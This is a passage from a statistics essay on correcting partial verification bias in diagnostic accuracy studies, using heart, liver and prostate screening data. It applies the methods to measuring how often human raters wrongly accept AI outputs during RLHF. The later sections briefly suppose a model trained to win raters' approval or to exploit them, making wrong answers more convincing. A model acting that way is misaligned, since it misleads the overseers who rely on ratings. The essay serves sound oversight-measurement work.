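The Begg–Greenes correction in effect fills in each missing grade with its expected value. Multiple imputation, which Harel and Zhou proposed for this problem in 2006, fills in each one with a definite grade drawn at random. In the running example, a computer would go through the 270 rejections that nobody re-graded and mark each one correct with a probability of about 6/30. It would then calculate both error rates from the completed table and repeat the process many times. It would also vary the 6/30 between repetitions, because that share is an estimate from only 30 outputs.

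The final estimate is the average over the repetitions. With M completed tables, Rubin's rule gives its variance as W + (1 + 1/M) × B, where W is the average variance within a table and B is the variance of the estimates between tables. Treating a single completed table as real data would leave out B and make the estimate look too precise.

Harel and Zhou concluded that their multiple imputation method was better than the Begg–Greenes correction. As Alonzo recounts, De Groot and colleagues later found computational errors in that work and compared the two methods themselves in 2011. The methods gave similar results when the reasons for checking were straightforward, and De Groot's group recommended multiple imputation when those reasons were complicated or unknown. Multiple imputation can easily use many recorded facts, but in its ordinary form it still assumes that grades are missing at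 random, so the recommendation needs some care.

A third group of methods resamples the patients. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, drew random samples from the checked patients, each the size of the checked group, with each patient's chance of selection proportional to the weight described above. Their 2025 method draws samples the size of the whole study instead. For the liver scans, it would draw 650 patients, with repeats, from the 344 checked ones. A "balanced" version also makes the diseased and healthy groups equal in size. This makes the sensitivity estimate less variable when disease is rare, but predictive values calculated directly from the balanced samples are invalid.

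Arifin and Yusof compared all of these methods on simulated patients. Disease affected 10% or 40% of the patients, each study had 200 or 1,000 of them, and doctors checked 80% of positive results and 40% of negative ones. The researchers generated 500 data sets for each combination of settings. These are the results for 200 patients, 40% of them diseased, with a true sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 90%:

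| Method | Average sensitivity | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Every patient checked | 60.3% | 5.5 |
| Naive estimate | 75.4% | 6.1 |
| Begg–Greenes correction | 60.8% | 7.5 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 60.8% | 7.5 |
| Multiple imputation | 60.5% | 7.6 |
| 2022 resampling | 60.5% | 11.8 |
| 2025 resampling | 61.0% | 9.4 |
| 2025 balanced resampling | 60.8% | 8.6 |

All the corrections remove nearly all of the bias. The 2025 methods are more precise than the 2022 one, but the Begg–Greenes formula had a smaller standard error than either of them in every setting, for both sensitivity and specificity. The advantage of resampling is that it produces an ordinary-looking data set on which a researcher can run any standard analysis. However, it adds no information about disease, and it is slow. Arifin and Yusof estimate that adding confidence intervals would make a ten-second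 procedure take a thousand times as long, or nearly three hours.

In one of Arifin and Yusof's (2022) simulations, with 200 patients, 10% disease and a true sensitivity of 90%, the naive estimates averaged about 91%, while the corrections averaged between 78% and 84%. Arifin and Yusof attribute the naive result to coincidence, because an estimate that is always too high can't be far wrong when the truth is already near 100%. The design of the simulation also contributed. They discarded any data set with an empty cell in its table, and in this setting about 45% of data sets would by chance contain no checked patient whose disease the test had missed. Discarding these left the data sets in which the test did worse. Even with every patient checked, the average was 87.5%, below the true 90%.

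On the liver scans, the corrections all give a sensitivity between 83.4% and 83.8% and a specificity of 73.8% or 73.9%. They agree less well on a second data set, in which 900 women had a breast examination with transmitted light and only 88 had a biopsy. The naive sensitivity of 79% falls to 29% with either the Begg–Greenes correction or weighting, but the 95% interval is 13% to 45% with Begg–Greenes and 18% to 55% with weighting. With so few patients checked, the choice of method affects the stated uncertainty more than the estimate. The R package *PVBcorrect*, available on CRAN, includes all of these methods, so they are easy to compare.

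### A correction that may have gone too far

Agreement between the methods doesn't show that their shared assumption is true. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* (El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret, 2022) re-analysed data from a test in which a doctor draws cells from a breast lump with a thin needle. The data covered 1,820 tumours from the Gustave Roussy Institute in France. Excluding suspect and unusable samples left 842 positive results and 771 negative ones.

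The best reference grade was histology, the examination of tissue under a microscope, but it was available for 95% of the positive results and only 18% of the negative ones. For most of the others, doctors relied on about 18 months of follow-up imaging. Pooling histology with follow-up, and leaving out patients who were lost to follow-up, gave a sensitivity of 97%. El Chamieh and colleagues then treated histology as the only reference grade and everything else as missing. The Begg–Greenes correction reduced the sensitivity to 86%, and multiple imputation, which also used variables such as age, tumour size and imaging category, reduced it to 87%. Specificity stayed above 99%.

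They regard the 97% as an overestimate, but their own table gives a reason to doubt the 86%. Histology found cancer in 24 (17%) of the 139 negative samples it covered, and the correction applies that rate to all the other negative samples. Follow-up covered 472 of those and found one cancer, whereas the correction implies about 82. Follow-up imaging does miss some cancers, but it would have had to miss nearly all of these, and El Chamieh and colleagues assumed in a separate analysis that it detects about 85%.

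More likely, the women who had histology after a negative needle test were unusual. Doctors ordered histology when a physical examination, imaging or the needle test was positive, so these women usually had it because of one of the other two. Imputation included the imaging category and still gave 87%, but the researchers did not have the clinical findings. If the follow-up results are roughly right, and the patients lost to follow-up resembled those who stayed, sensitivity is about 97% and the correction made the estimate worse.

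The same thing could happen to raters if experts re-graded rejected outputs only when a user appealed. Suppose 15 of 30 appealed outputs were correct, but only 60 of all 300 rejected outputs were. The correction would give an estimate of 150 correct outputs among the rejections, and so a false-positive rate of 52% and a false-negative rate of 22%, when the true rates are 40% and 10%.

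## Heart scans in which few negative results were checked

Heart scans are an older case than the needle test, and a more extreme one because doctors checked hardly any of the negative results. Cecil, Kosinski and colleagues studied thallium scans in *The importance of work-up (verification) bias correction* (1996). These scans use a radioactive tracer to show whether the heart muscle gets enough blood under stress. The reference grade came from coronary angiography, an invasive X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. A narrowing of more than 50%, judged by eye, counted as disease.

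Cecil and colleagues started with 4,354 scan reports from 1986 to 1992. They excluded patients who had already had a heart attack or an angiogram, which left 2,688. Only 471 of these had an angiogram within 90 days of the scan. Arifin and Yusof give the full counts, using the version of the data that Kosinski and Barnhart re-analysed in 2003.

| | Diseased | Not diseased | Not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
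| Abnormal scan | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| Normal scan | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |
| Total | 200 | 271 | 2,217 | 2,688 |

Among the checked patients, sensitivity was 97.5% and specificity was 14.4%. The Begg–Greenes correction changes sensitivity to 81.9% and specificity to 59.2%. In the terms used for raters, the false-positive rate falls from 86% to 41% and the false-negative rate rises from 2.5% to 18%.

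### Why specificity looked so poor

A specificity of 14% would mean that six out of every seven healthy people had an abnormal scan. The figure is this low because healthy people with normal scans rarely had an angiogram. Doctors referred 30% of patients with abnormal scans for an angiogram, but only 3.5% of those with normal scans, a ratio of 8.6. The correction implies that about 1,121 healthy patients had normal scans and 773 had abnormal ones. After referral, the data included only 39 of the healthy patients with normal scans, compared with 232 of those with abnormal scans.

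The effect is simplest to see in odds. The corrected specificity of 59.2% is odds of 1.45 to 1, and dividing by 8.6 gives 0.17 to 1, which is the naive 14.4%. The odds for sensitivity are multiplied by the same factor, rising from 4.5 to 1 to 39 to 1, so the product of the two odds stays at about 6.6. The product is also unchanged in the running example, where it is 13.5 both for all 1,000 outputs and for the naive estimate with 30 rejections re-graded. So if the experts choose at random within each verdict, even a badly unbalanced re-grade can measure how well raters tell correct outputs from wrong ones overall, but not how the raters' mistakes divide into false positives and false negatives.

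The naive figures could be seen to be wrong even without the correction. If the scan were abnormal in 97.5% of diseased patients and 86% of healthy ones, at least 86% of all patients would have had abnormal scans, but only 53% did. A similar check works for raters. In the running example, with 30 rejections re-graded, the naive estimates imply that raters accept 87% of wrong outputs and 99% of correct ones. They would then have accepted at least 87% of all outputs, but they accepted only 70%.

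Cardiologists were slow to notice verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Philbrick, Horwitz and Feinstein that found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease. Philbrick also followed 205 consecutive exercise tests at two hospital laboratories. A typical accuracy study would have included only 3% of them, or about six people, after the usual exclusions for ineligible patients, unclear results and missing angiograms.

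The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the five patients who had a normal scan but turned out to be diseased. It would have been 85% with four such patients among the 44, and 79% with six. Arifin and Yusof's 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 68% to 93%, whereas the interval for specificity is only 55% to 62%. The title of Cronin and Vickers' paper describes such corrections as inadequate when there are few false negatives, as there are here.

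### When doctors' reasons track the disease

Those 44 people were probably unusual, and if so, the way they were selected matters more than the sampling error. Patients with a normal scan ordinarily go on to an invasive procedure only if something else points to disease, such as typical chest pain or a worrying family history. If the database doesn't record that reason, the missing-at-random assumption fails.

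In 1993 Zhou extended the Begg–Greenes method to this situation. As Arifin and Yusof describe it, the analyst supplies a ratio *k* for each test result, which is the chance that doctors check a diseased patient divided by the chance that they check a healthy one. If *s* checked patients with that result were diseased and *r* were not, the estimated share with disease among everyone with that result is

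- *s* / (*s* + *k* × *r*)

A checked healthy patient counts *k* times because a healthy patient's chance of being checked was only 1/*k* of a diseased patient's. With *k* = 1 for both results, this is the ordinary correction. The data do not reveal *k*, so Zhou's method takes a range of values and returns a range of estimates. For the thallium scans, a ratio of 3 has these effects:

| *k* for normal scans | *k* for abnormal scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
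|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 81.9% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 1 | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 68.4% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 3 | 85.7% | 52.2% |

If doctors picked out the diseased patients equally well in both groups, the errors in sensitivity partly cancel. The errors are largest if doctors did so in only one group. Sensitivity then ranges from 68% to 93%. This range is about as wide as the interval from sampling error, but a larger study of the same kind would not narrow it.

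This problem looks worse in a heart study that Alonzo cites, although he uses it to illustrate the ordinary correction. Iglesias-Garriz and colleagues gave 487 emergency patients with chest pain a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart under stress. Doctors sent 50 of the 80 patients with positive results for an angiogram, but only 28 of the 407 with negative results. Correction lowers the estimated sensitivity from 74% to 24% and raises the estimated specificity from 65% to 94%.

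Of those 28 patients with negative results, 15 had coronary disease. The correction assumes that the same proportion of all 407 patients with negative results had it, which is more than half, or about 218 people. It seems much more likely that doctors had good reasons to suspect disease in the 28. If diseased patients with negative results were three times as likely as healthy ones to have an angiogram, sensitivity would be 38%, and if they were ten times as likely, it would be 62%. The naive estimate is certainly wrong, but I wouldn't trust the corrected one either.

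Much weaker selection also makes estimates somewhat less accurate. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) simulated studies of algorithms that detect disease from health records, in which reviewers checked every positive result and a sample of the negatives. In a stress test, the researchers made the odds of review 1.2 times as high for diseased patients as for healthy patients at similar risk. This lowered the estimates of sensitivity, and their 95% intervals contained the true value less often. In the running example, a ratio of 1.2 among the rejected outputs would raise the estimated false-negative rate from 10% to about 11.4%, and the false-positive rate from 40% to 41%.

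### A model of disease, test and verification

Kosinski and Barnhart tried to estimate the dependence on disease instead of assuming a value for it. They split the chance of everything that happens to a patient into three parts, which multiply together. With D for disease, T for the test result, V for verification and X for other recorded facts, the parts are

1. P(D | X), which is how common the disease is among patients of that kind
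2. P(T | D, X), which contains the sensitivity and specificity
3. P(V | T, D, X), which describes how doctors decide whom to check.

Each part of the model has its own logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. If disease has no effect in the third regression, grades are missing at random. *Verification Biases*, a worked analysis of the thallium data, fits the model with that restriction and gets exactly the Begg–Greenes result.

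Nobody knows whether an unchecked patient is diseased, so the fitting procedure enters each one twice, once as diseased and once as healthy. The two copies have weights that add up to one. The procedure then alternates between two steps:

1. Fit the three regressions to the weighted data.
2. Use the fitted regressions to recalculate how likely each unchecked patient is to be diseased, given the test result, the other recorded facts and the lack of an angiogram, and set the weights accordingly.

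It stops when the estimates barely change. This is an example of the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which statisticians use for many kinds of missing data.

The data may not contain enough information to fit the third regression. Without other recorded facts about the patients, the thallium table has six observed counts with a known total, so five of them can vary freely. The model has six unknowns: the disease rate, sensitivity, specificity, the baseline chance of an angiogram, and the effects of the scan result and of disease on that chance. Many combinations of these values therefore fit the table perfectly. Alonzo says the approach needs several tests or some recorded facts about the patients.

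Arifin and Yusof nevertheless run the model on the thallium data without any such facts and report a sensitivity of 71.2% and a specificity of 64.4%. These estimates fit the table no better than the Begg–Greenes ones. They also imply that, among patients with abnormal scans, 47% of those without disease had an angiogram but only 21% of those with disease did, which would be unusual in cardiology. The standard error for sensitivity is 4.7 points, compared with 6.4 for Begg–Greenes, so a reader might well prefer this estimate even though it is less trustworthy.

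Including whether the patient was at least 60 years old hardly changes the estimates, but it widens the interval for sensitivity from 62–80% to 51–89%. Including age gives more counts than unknowns only if the analyst also assumes that its effects are simple, for example that it changes the odds of an angiogram by the same factor for diseased and healthy patients. Alonzo notes that one can test the missing-at-random assumption by checking whether disease has an effect in the third regression, but the test is only as reliable as the assumptions about age's effects.

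### Every answer the data allow

Kosinski and Barnhart accepted that adjusting for this kind of selection rests on "ultimately uncheckable assumptions". *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* describes two ways to deal with that. A local analysis fits a model and varies its assumptions around the fitted values. A global analysis assumes nothing about how doctors chose patients and reports the whole test ignorance region.

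The thallium data have two unknowns instead of the single one in the accepted-only example: how many of the 996 unchecked patients with abnormal scans were diseased, and how many of the 1,221 with normal scans. Call these numbers *a* and *b*. Then

- sensitivity = (195 + *a*) / (200 + *a* + *b*)
- specificity = (1,260 − *b*) / (2,488 − *a* − *b*)

Across all possible values of *a* and *b*, sensitivity ranges from 14% to 99.6% and specificity from 3% to 84%, which is too wide to guide the choice of a scan. The region of possible pairs still excludes the naive pair, because a sensitivity of 97.5% is possible only if specificity is between 51% and 84%. *An Interactive Web-Based Tool for Detecting Verification (Work-up) Bias* describes a calculator that draws this butterfly-shaped region and treats any pair of estimates outside it as biased, though a pair inside it can still be wrong.

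A study of raters could use both the global analysis, which is best for showing how much of an answer comes from the data, and the local one, which is best for exploring plausible assumptions.

### Appealed rejections in the running example

Suppose experts re-grade all 700 accepted outputs and 60 of the 300 rejected ones, many of them because authors appealed. As in the earlier example of appeals, the re-graded rejections include too many correct outputs, because a rejected output is three times as likely to reach the experts if it is correct. Of the 300 rejected outputs, 60 are correct and 240 are wrong, so the experts will on average see about 26 correct outputs and 34 wrong ones.

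The Begg–Greenes correction scales these up to 130 correct and 170 wrong. This gives a false-positive rate of 160/330, or about 48%, and a false-negative rate of 130/670, or about 19%. The true rates are 40% and 10%. Both estimates are too high because the correction counts about 70 wrong outputs as correct, which shrinks the denominator of the false-positive rate and more than doubles the numerator of the false-negative rate.

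An analyst who suspects this can apply Zhou's ratio, *k*, to the rejected outputs. If a correct rejection was *k* times as likely as a wrong one to be among the 60, the estimated number of correct rejections is 300 × 26 / (26 + 34*k*). The ratio isn't needed for the accepted outputs, because the experts graded all of them.

| Assumed ratio *k* | Correct among the 300 rejected | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
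|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 181 | 57% | 25% |
| 1 (Begg–Greenes) | 130 | 48% | 19% |
| 2 | 83 | 42% | 13% |
| 3 (the true ratio) | 61 | 40% | 10% |
| 5 | 40 | 38% | 7% |
| No assumption about *k* | 26 to 266 | 37% to 82% | 5% to 33% |

The last row is the global analysis, which fixes only the 26 correct and 34 wrong rejections that the experts saw and allows any split of the other 240 between correct and wrong. Those counts also cap the ratio *k* at about 8, since a higher value would require fewer than 26 correct rejections in total.

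A team could report the rates for *k* from 1 to 5, say that it expects correct outputs to dominate the appeals, and give the wider limits beside them. The false-positive rate would then be 38% to 48% and the false-negative rate 7% to 19%. The team should choose the range based on how outputs reached the experts, before seeing which ratio gives the more convenient answer. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. At a ratio of 3, the error from the 60 re-graded rejections alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 38% to 43% for the false-positive rate and 7% to 14% for the false-negative rate.

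It also helps to report the ratio at which a conclusion would change. In this example, raters accept fewer than half of the wrong outputs as long as *k* is above about 0.87. Disputing that conclusion means arguing that experts were noticeably more likely to see a rejected output if it was wrong than if it was correct, which is hard to believe when appeals drive the process.

Comparing two models needs more care, because the ratio may differ between them. Suppose experts re-graded a random sample of rejections before a round of RLHF and relied on appeals afterwards. Even if the raters and the mix of outputs stayed the same, the estimated false-positive rate would rise from 40% to 48%, and the team might conclude that training had taught the model to exploit its raters. The team could make the same mistake if it used appeals both times but authors got better at recognising mistaken rejections.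 Re-grading a random sample of rejections for each model would show whether the rate had really risen.

### Patients who agreed to an angiogram in advance

Arranging the check before the test is the surest way to stop the test result from influencing who gets checked. Froelicher and colleagues did this in *The electrocardiographic exercise test in a population with reduced workup bias* (1998). The exercise test records the heart's electrical activity during exertion to detect signs of poor blood supply. They studied 814 consecutive patients with angina, a chest pain typical of heart disease, at 12 Veterans Affairs medical centres in the United States. All of the patients had agreed to have both the exercise test and an angiogram.

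Read by eye, the test had a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 85%. Froelicher and colleagues report that this sensitivity was lower, and the specificity higher, than in previous studies, as one would expect if ordinary referral had distorted those studies. A calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. If the test's true accuracy were 45% and 85%, and doctors then chose patients for angiograms by test result alone, the checked patients would give these figures:

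| How often doctors check positive results | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| As often as negative ones | 45% | 85% |
| Twice as often | 62% | 74% |
| 8.6 times as often, as with thallium | 88% | 40% |

Checking positive results somewhat more often than negative ones is enough to make a test that misses most disease appear to catch most of it.

Referral may not explain all of the difference from earlier studies, however. Some of the bias probably remained, because a quarter of the patients had already been tested, which may have affected who came to the clinics. The populations also differed. Veterans Affairs patients are mostly men, all those in this study had angina, and half turned out to have coronary disease. The exercise test detects disease in several arteries better than disease in one, and it works better when patients can raise their heart rate further.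 Ordinary referral tends to send the sickest patients for angiograms, so earlier studies may have included more patients with easily detected disease. In *Lessons learned from studies of the standard exercise ECG test*, Froelicher, Fearon and colleagues likewise stress how much a test's measured accuracy depends on the choice of patients.

The 45% and 85% figures also don't automatically apply to people without symptoms. Green (1985), in *The effect of validation group bias on screening tests*, considered the case where people with symptoms are more likely to have a positive exercise test than people with equally severe disease and no symptoms. Accuracy measured in people with symptoms would then be wrong for screening the general population, by an amount that depends on how many people in that population have symptoms. Having patients agree to the angiogram in advance doesn't help with this,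 because the study still includes only people with chest pain.

Researchers studying raters can copy the design more easily than cardiologists can, because they don't need patients' consent. They can choose which outputs experts will grade before any rater sees them, so that the raters' verdicts can't influence the choice. The chosen outputs must still resemble the ones the researchers want to draw conclusions about. Error rates measured on easy questions, where most mistakes are obvious, may be a poor guide to how raters perform on long answers from a model trained to win their approval.

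## Prostate screening in which only positive results led to a biopsy

For years, prostate screening followed the opposite order, with tests first and a biopsy only for men who tested positive. Doctors measured prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate releases into the blood, and felt the gland in a rectal examination. A PSA level above 4 ng/mL or a suspicious examination counted as positive. Few other men had a biopsy, so nobody knew how many cancers both tests missed. A missed cancer corresponds to a correct output that a rater rejected.

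In a trial of 6,630 men, *Comparison of digital rectal examination and serum prostate specific antigen*, doctors biopsied 1,167 men and found 264 cancers. PSA was high in 216 of the men with cancer (82%), and the rectal examination was suspicious in 146 (55%). Both percentages leave out cancers that neither test picked up, so they don't measure sensitivity, though they are easily mistaken for it.

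### A correction, and the biopsies that tested it

In 2003 Punglia and colleagues tried to estimate the missed cancers statistically. *Lowdown on PSA levels* (Karr, 2003) describes their data from 6,691 men screened in St. Louis between 1995 and 2001. Doctors had biopsied 705 of them because of a PSA level above 2.6, a suspicious rectal examination or both. The team fitted a logistic regression to the biopsied men and used it to predict every other man's chance of cancer from facts such as PSA, age, race and family history. They then recalculated the test's accuracy as if every man had had a biopsy. They estimated that a PSA threshold of 4.1 missed 82% of cancers in men under 60 and 65% in older men, and suggested considering a threshold of 2.6.

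Punglia's team warned that unrecorded factors might have influenced both who had a biopsy and who had cancer. Their regression also had to extrapolate to men with a low PSA and a normal examination, because none of them had a biopsy. Suppose cancer is found in half of the biopsied men with both a high PSA and a suspicious examination, a quarter of those with only a high PSA, and a tenth of those with only a suspicious examination. These are odds of 1 to 1, 1 to 3 and 1 to 9. If each sign multiplies the odds by the same factor whether or not the other is present, a suspicious examination multiplies them by three and a high PSA by nine. Men with neither sign then have odds of 1 to 27, or a 3.6% chance of cancer. But the true figure could be 15% and the biopsy results would be the same.

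The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial tested a drug in 18,882 men aged 55 or over who had a PSA level of at most 3.0 and a normal rectal examination when they joined. The men had both tests every year, and doctors recommended a biopsy if PSA rose above 4.0 or the examination was abnormal. After seven years, the doctors also recommended a biopsy to every man without a cancer diagnosis, which provided biopsies from men whose results had been negative. Alonzo nevertheless cites the trial as one in which only positive results led to a biopsy.

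*Prevalence of prostate cancer among men with a prostate-specific antigen level* (Coltman, Crawford and colleagues, 2004) reports on 2,950 men in the placebo group who had normal results throughout and then had the final biopsy. The biopsy found cancer in 449 of them (15.2%). The share with cancer rose steadily with PSA, from 6.6% of men with levels of 0.5 or less to 26.9% of men with levels between 3.1 and 4.0.

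With these biopsies, Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, in *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level*, could calculate PSA's accuracy at several thresholds:

| PSA threshold (ng/mL) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 83.4% | 38.9% |
| 2.1 | 52.6% | 72.5% |
| 3.1 | 32.2% | 86.7% |
| 4.1 | 20.5% | 93.8% |

So at about the usual threshold, the test missed four out of five cancers. Some bias may remain, because only 65% of the placebo men in this analysis ever had a biopsy. The trial also excluded men whose PSA was above 3.0 at the start, which removed some of the cancers that are easiest to detect.

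Punglia's correction therefore correctly showed that the usual threshold misses most cancers. It was less accurate for the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a man with cancer has a higher PSA than a man without it. A useless test scores 0.5. The corrected AUC for men under 60 was 0.86, whereas Ankerst and colleagues found 0.70 in men under 70. The choice of men may explain part of this gap, but the correction also seems to have been inaccurate at very low PSA levels. Cronin and Vickers calculated from the published results that it allowed for no cancers among roughly 2,300 men under 60 with a PSA below 0.9. They would expect well over 100, based on the prevention trial.

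Many of the newly found cancers may not have needed to be detected. Zepf, in *Tips from Other Journals*, relays a caution that autopsy studies had already suggested a cancer rate of about 15%, and that cancers at low PSA levels are less likely to matter clinically. Only 67 of the 449 cancers had a Gleason score, a measure of how aggressive the cells look, of 7 or more. PSA also performs better when only aggressive cancers are counted, with an AUC of 0.83 for Gleason scores of 8 or more. Raters' error rates will likewise depend on where experts draw the line between correct and wrong outputs, so a study should set that line before re-grading begins.

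### Comparing two tests when neither rate is known

PSA and the rectal examination can still be compared without any biopsies of men who were negative on both, in the same way as Broemeling's CT and MRI scans. Let *H* be the unknown number of healthy men. If *a* healthy men have a high PSA and *b* have a suspicious rectal examination, then

- false-positive rate of PSA = *a* / *H*
- false-positive rate of the examination = *b* / *H*
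- ratio of the two rates = (*a* / *H*) / (*b* / *H*) = *a* / *b*

Every man counted in *a* or *b* had at least one positive result, so the biopsies reveal both numbers, and *H* cancels. The ratio of the two sensitivities can be calculated in the same way, because the unknown number of cancers cancels. Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021), in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, credit the use of these ratios in screening to Schatzkin and colleagues (1987).

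In the trial of 6,630 men, biopsies found cancer in 216 men with a high PSA (32% of those biopsied) and 146 men with a suspicious examination (21%). About 459 biopsied men with a high PSA and 549 with a suspicious examination therefore did not have cancer. PSA's sensitivity was 1.48 times that of the examination (216/146), and its false-positive rate was 0.84 times as high (459/549).

The rates themselves depend on how many men with two negative results had cancer. About 26% of the men were positive on at least one test, so the 1,167 biopsied men correspond to about 3,321 men with two negative results.

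| Cancer among men negative on both tests | PSA sensitivity | Examination sensitivity | PSA false-positive rate | Examination false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored (naive estimate) | 82% | 55% | 51% | 61% |
| None | 82% | 55% | 11% | 13% |
| 15.2%, as in the prevention trial | 28% | 19% | 12% | 15% |

PSA's sensitivity falls from 82% to 28% as the assumption changes, but it is 1.48 times the examination's in every row. The ratios assume that men with a positive result on either test were equally likely to have a biopsy. About a third of the men with positive results had no biopsy, but the biopsy rates were similar, at roughly 68% after a high PSA and 70% after a suspicious examination.

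### Raters with and without assistance

Researchers can use the same method to test whether assistance makes raters harder to fool. Suppose two groups judge the 1,000 outputs of the running example. One group works alone and gives the same verdicts as before, while the other sees an AI system's critique of each output. Experts re-grade all 740 outputs that at least one group accepted.

| | Wrong | Correct |
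|---|---|---|
| Both groups accept | 80 | 490 |
| Only unassisted raters accept | 80 | 50 |
| Only assisted raters accept | 20 | 20 |
| Both groups reject (260 outputs) | unknown | unknown |

Unassisted raters accepted 160 wrong outputs and assisted raters accepted 100, so assistance multiplied the false-positive rate by 100/160, or 0.625 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.73). The true rates are 40% and 25%, but the experts don't need to know them to calculate this ratio.

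Assistance also reduced the number of correct outputs accepted, from 540 to 510. *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* expresses such a trade-off as the number of extra false positives for each extra true positive. Here, raters without assistance accept 60 more wrong outputs and 30 more correct ones, or two extra wrong outputs for each extra correct one. This ratio would change if the model were wrong more or less often.

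The unknown number of correct outputs does not cancel out of the ratio of false-negative rates. The experts know how many correct outputs each group accepted, but how many each group rejected depends on the 260 outputs that nobody re-graded. Assisted raters have 2.5 times the false-negative rate of unassisted raters if none of those 260 is correct, and 1.1 times if all of them are. The true ratio is 1.5.

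If the experts checked only the outputs that unassisted raters had accepted, they would see that assisted raters accepted 80 of 160 wrong outputs, but they would miss the other 20 wrong outputs that assisted raters accepted. This would make assistance look better than it is. Scores cause a related problem. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* warns that researchers can choose the wrong test when people with low scores on both tests count as healthy unless symptoms reveal their disease. If experts re-grade only outputs that a rater scored at least 5 out of 7, the cancellation works for a cutoff of 5 or higher but not for a cutoff of 4.

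The two groups of raters can judge different outputs. As van de Ven and colleagues explain, Schatzkin's result also holds for separate groups of people if disease is equally common in both. A team could randomly divide 2,000 outputs from one model between assisted and unassisted raters. With the same error rates, the interval for the ratio would widen to about 0.49 to 0.79 despite the doubled number of outputs, because chance differences between the two halves would no longer cancel.

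Random division works only if raters judge everything they receive. Van de Ven and colleagues discuss a cervical screening trial that compared samples women took themselves with samples taken by a clinician. More women dropped out of the clinician group, and women who avoid screening tend to have a higher risk of disease. If unassisted raters could skip difficult outputs, they might cause the same imbalance.

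Under the method proposed for this problem, anyone who is positive on one test also gets the other. Applied to raters, the method relies on the wrong outputs that both groups accept. Unassisted raters accept 80 of the 100 wrong outputs that assisted raters accept, and assisted raters accept 80 of the 160 that unassisted raters accept. Dividing 80/100 by 80/160 gives 1.6, which is again the ratio of 40% to 25%. The method still works if one half contains more wrong outputs than the other, as long as the chance that both groups accept a wrong output is the same in each half.

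### Why two models cannot be compared in this way

Two models have two unknown numbers of wrong outputs, which don't cancel in the ratio of their false-positive rates. In an earlier example, further training cut the wrong outputs from 400 to 200 in 1,000 but raised the share of them that raters accepted from 40% to 60%. Experts who re-grade the accepted outputs find 160 wrong ones before the training and 120 after it. If the team took 120/160 as the ratio of false-positive rates, it would conclude that the rate had fallen by a quarter, when it had risen by half. If the team knew from software tests that the later model was wrong half as often, it could correct the ratio to 0.75 × 400/200, or 1.5.

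Medical researchers face the same limit when they compare groups of patients. In *Racial differences in operating characteristics of prostate cancer screening tests*, 48% of black men with a high PSA had cancer, compared with 34% of white men. This doesn't show that the test's false-positive rate was lower in black men, because cancer may have been more common among them. Comparing PSA with the rectal examination within each group avoids the problem. PSA produced significantly fewer false positives than the examination in white men, but not in black men. Pepe and Alonzo (2001) developed regression methods for this kind of comparison, which let the ratio of two tests' false-positive rates vary with a patient's characteristics.

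A study of RLHF could use this idea by comparing assisted with unassisted raters before and after training. Before training, unassisted raters accept 160 wrong outputs and assisted raters accept 100, a ratio of 1.6. Suppose after training they accept 120 and 50 of the remaining 200 wrong outputs, a ratio of 2.4. The two ratios can be compared because each comes from a single model's outputs, so the number of wrong outputs cancels. The increase would be evidence that training had made wrong outputs more convincing to unassisted raters relative to assisted ones.

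However, the ratio would not change if training raised both groups' false-positive rates by the same factor. If assisted raters accepted 75 wrong outputs after training instead of 50, for example, the ratio would stay at 1.6 even though both rates had risen by half. The comparison is therefore most useful if the assistance gives raters information that a persuasive answer can't easily distort, such as the results of running the code.

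### When a few missed cases decide the answer

Re-grading some rejected outputs would let a team estimate the rates themselves, but Cronin and Vickers object that the result can depend on a handful of cases. In their example of 500 screened patients, the corrected sensitivity of 57% rests on five cancers found among 40 of the 400 patients with normal images. Finding two cancers would give 77%, one would give 87%, and none would give 100%. Each cancer among the 40 stands for ten among the 400, so small chance differences change the estimate a lot.

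Cronin and Vickers simulated 5,000 people, a tenth of them ill, who took a test with a true AUC of 0.75. In the most realistic version, doctors checked 10% of the people, and the chance of being checked rose from 0.6% for the lowest tenth of test results to 34% for the highest. Cronin and Vickers repeated the simulation 2,000 times and corrected the AUC each time.

| People checked | Average corrected AUC | Middle 95% of estimates | 95% intervals containing the truth |
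|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, mostly with high results | 0.758 | 0.577 to 0.860 | 77% |
| 60%, mostly with high results | 0.750 | 0.713 to 0.786 | 93% |
| 10%, spread more evenly | 0.751 | 0.677 to 0.820 | 93% |
| 60%, almost none with low results | 0.728 | 0.552 to 0.819 | 67% |

On average, the correction removes nearly all of the bias in the first three rows, but the estimate from a single study could still be far from the truth. By their estimate, the study of 5,000 people in the first row is about as precise as a study of 100 people in which everyone is checked. The last two rows show that checking more people doesn't help if the extra checks go to people with high results. Checking 10% of people fairly evenly was much better than checking 60% but almost no one with a low result.

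Published studies have the same weakness. Dannecker and colleagues reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test in 435 women, but they had found no false negatives, and a single one would have reduced the figure to 70%. One cancer among Punglia's younger men with a very low PSA would have lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.78. Bootstrapping doesn't solve this, because resampling data without a false negative cannot produce one. In contrast, a heart study by Miller and colleagues had 32 false negatives and a corrected sensitivity of 65%. With 25 or 40 false negatives instead, the estimate would have changed only to 68% or 62%.

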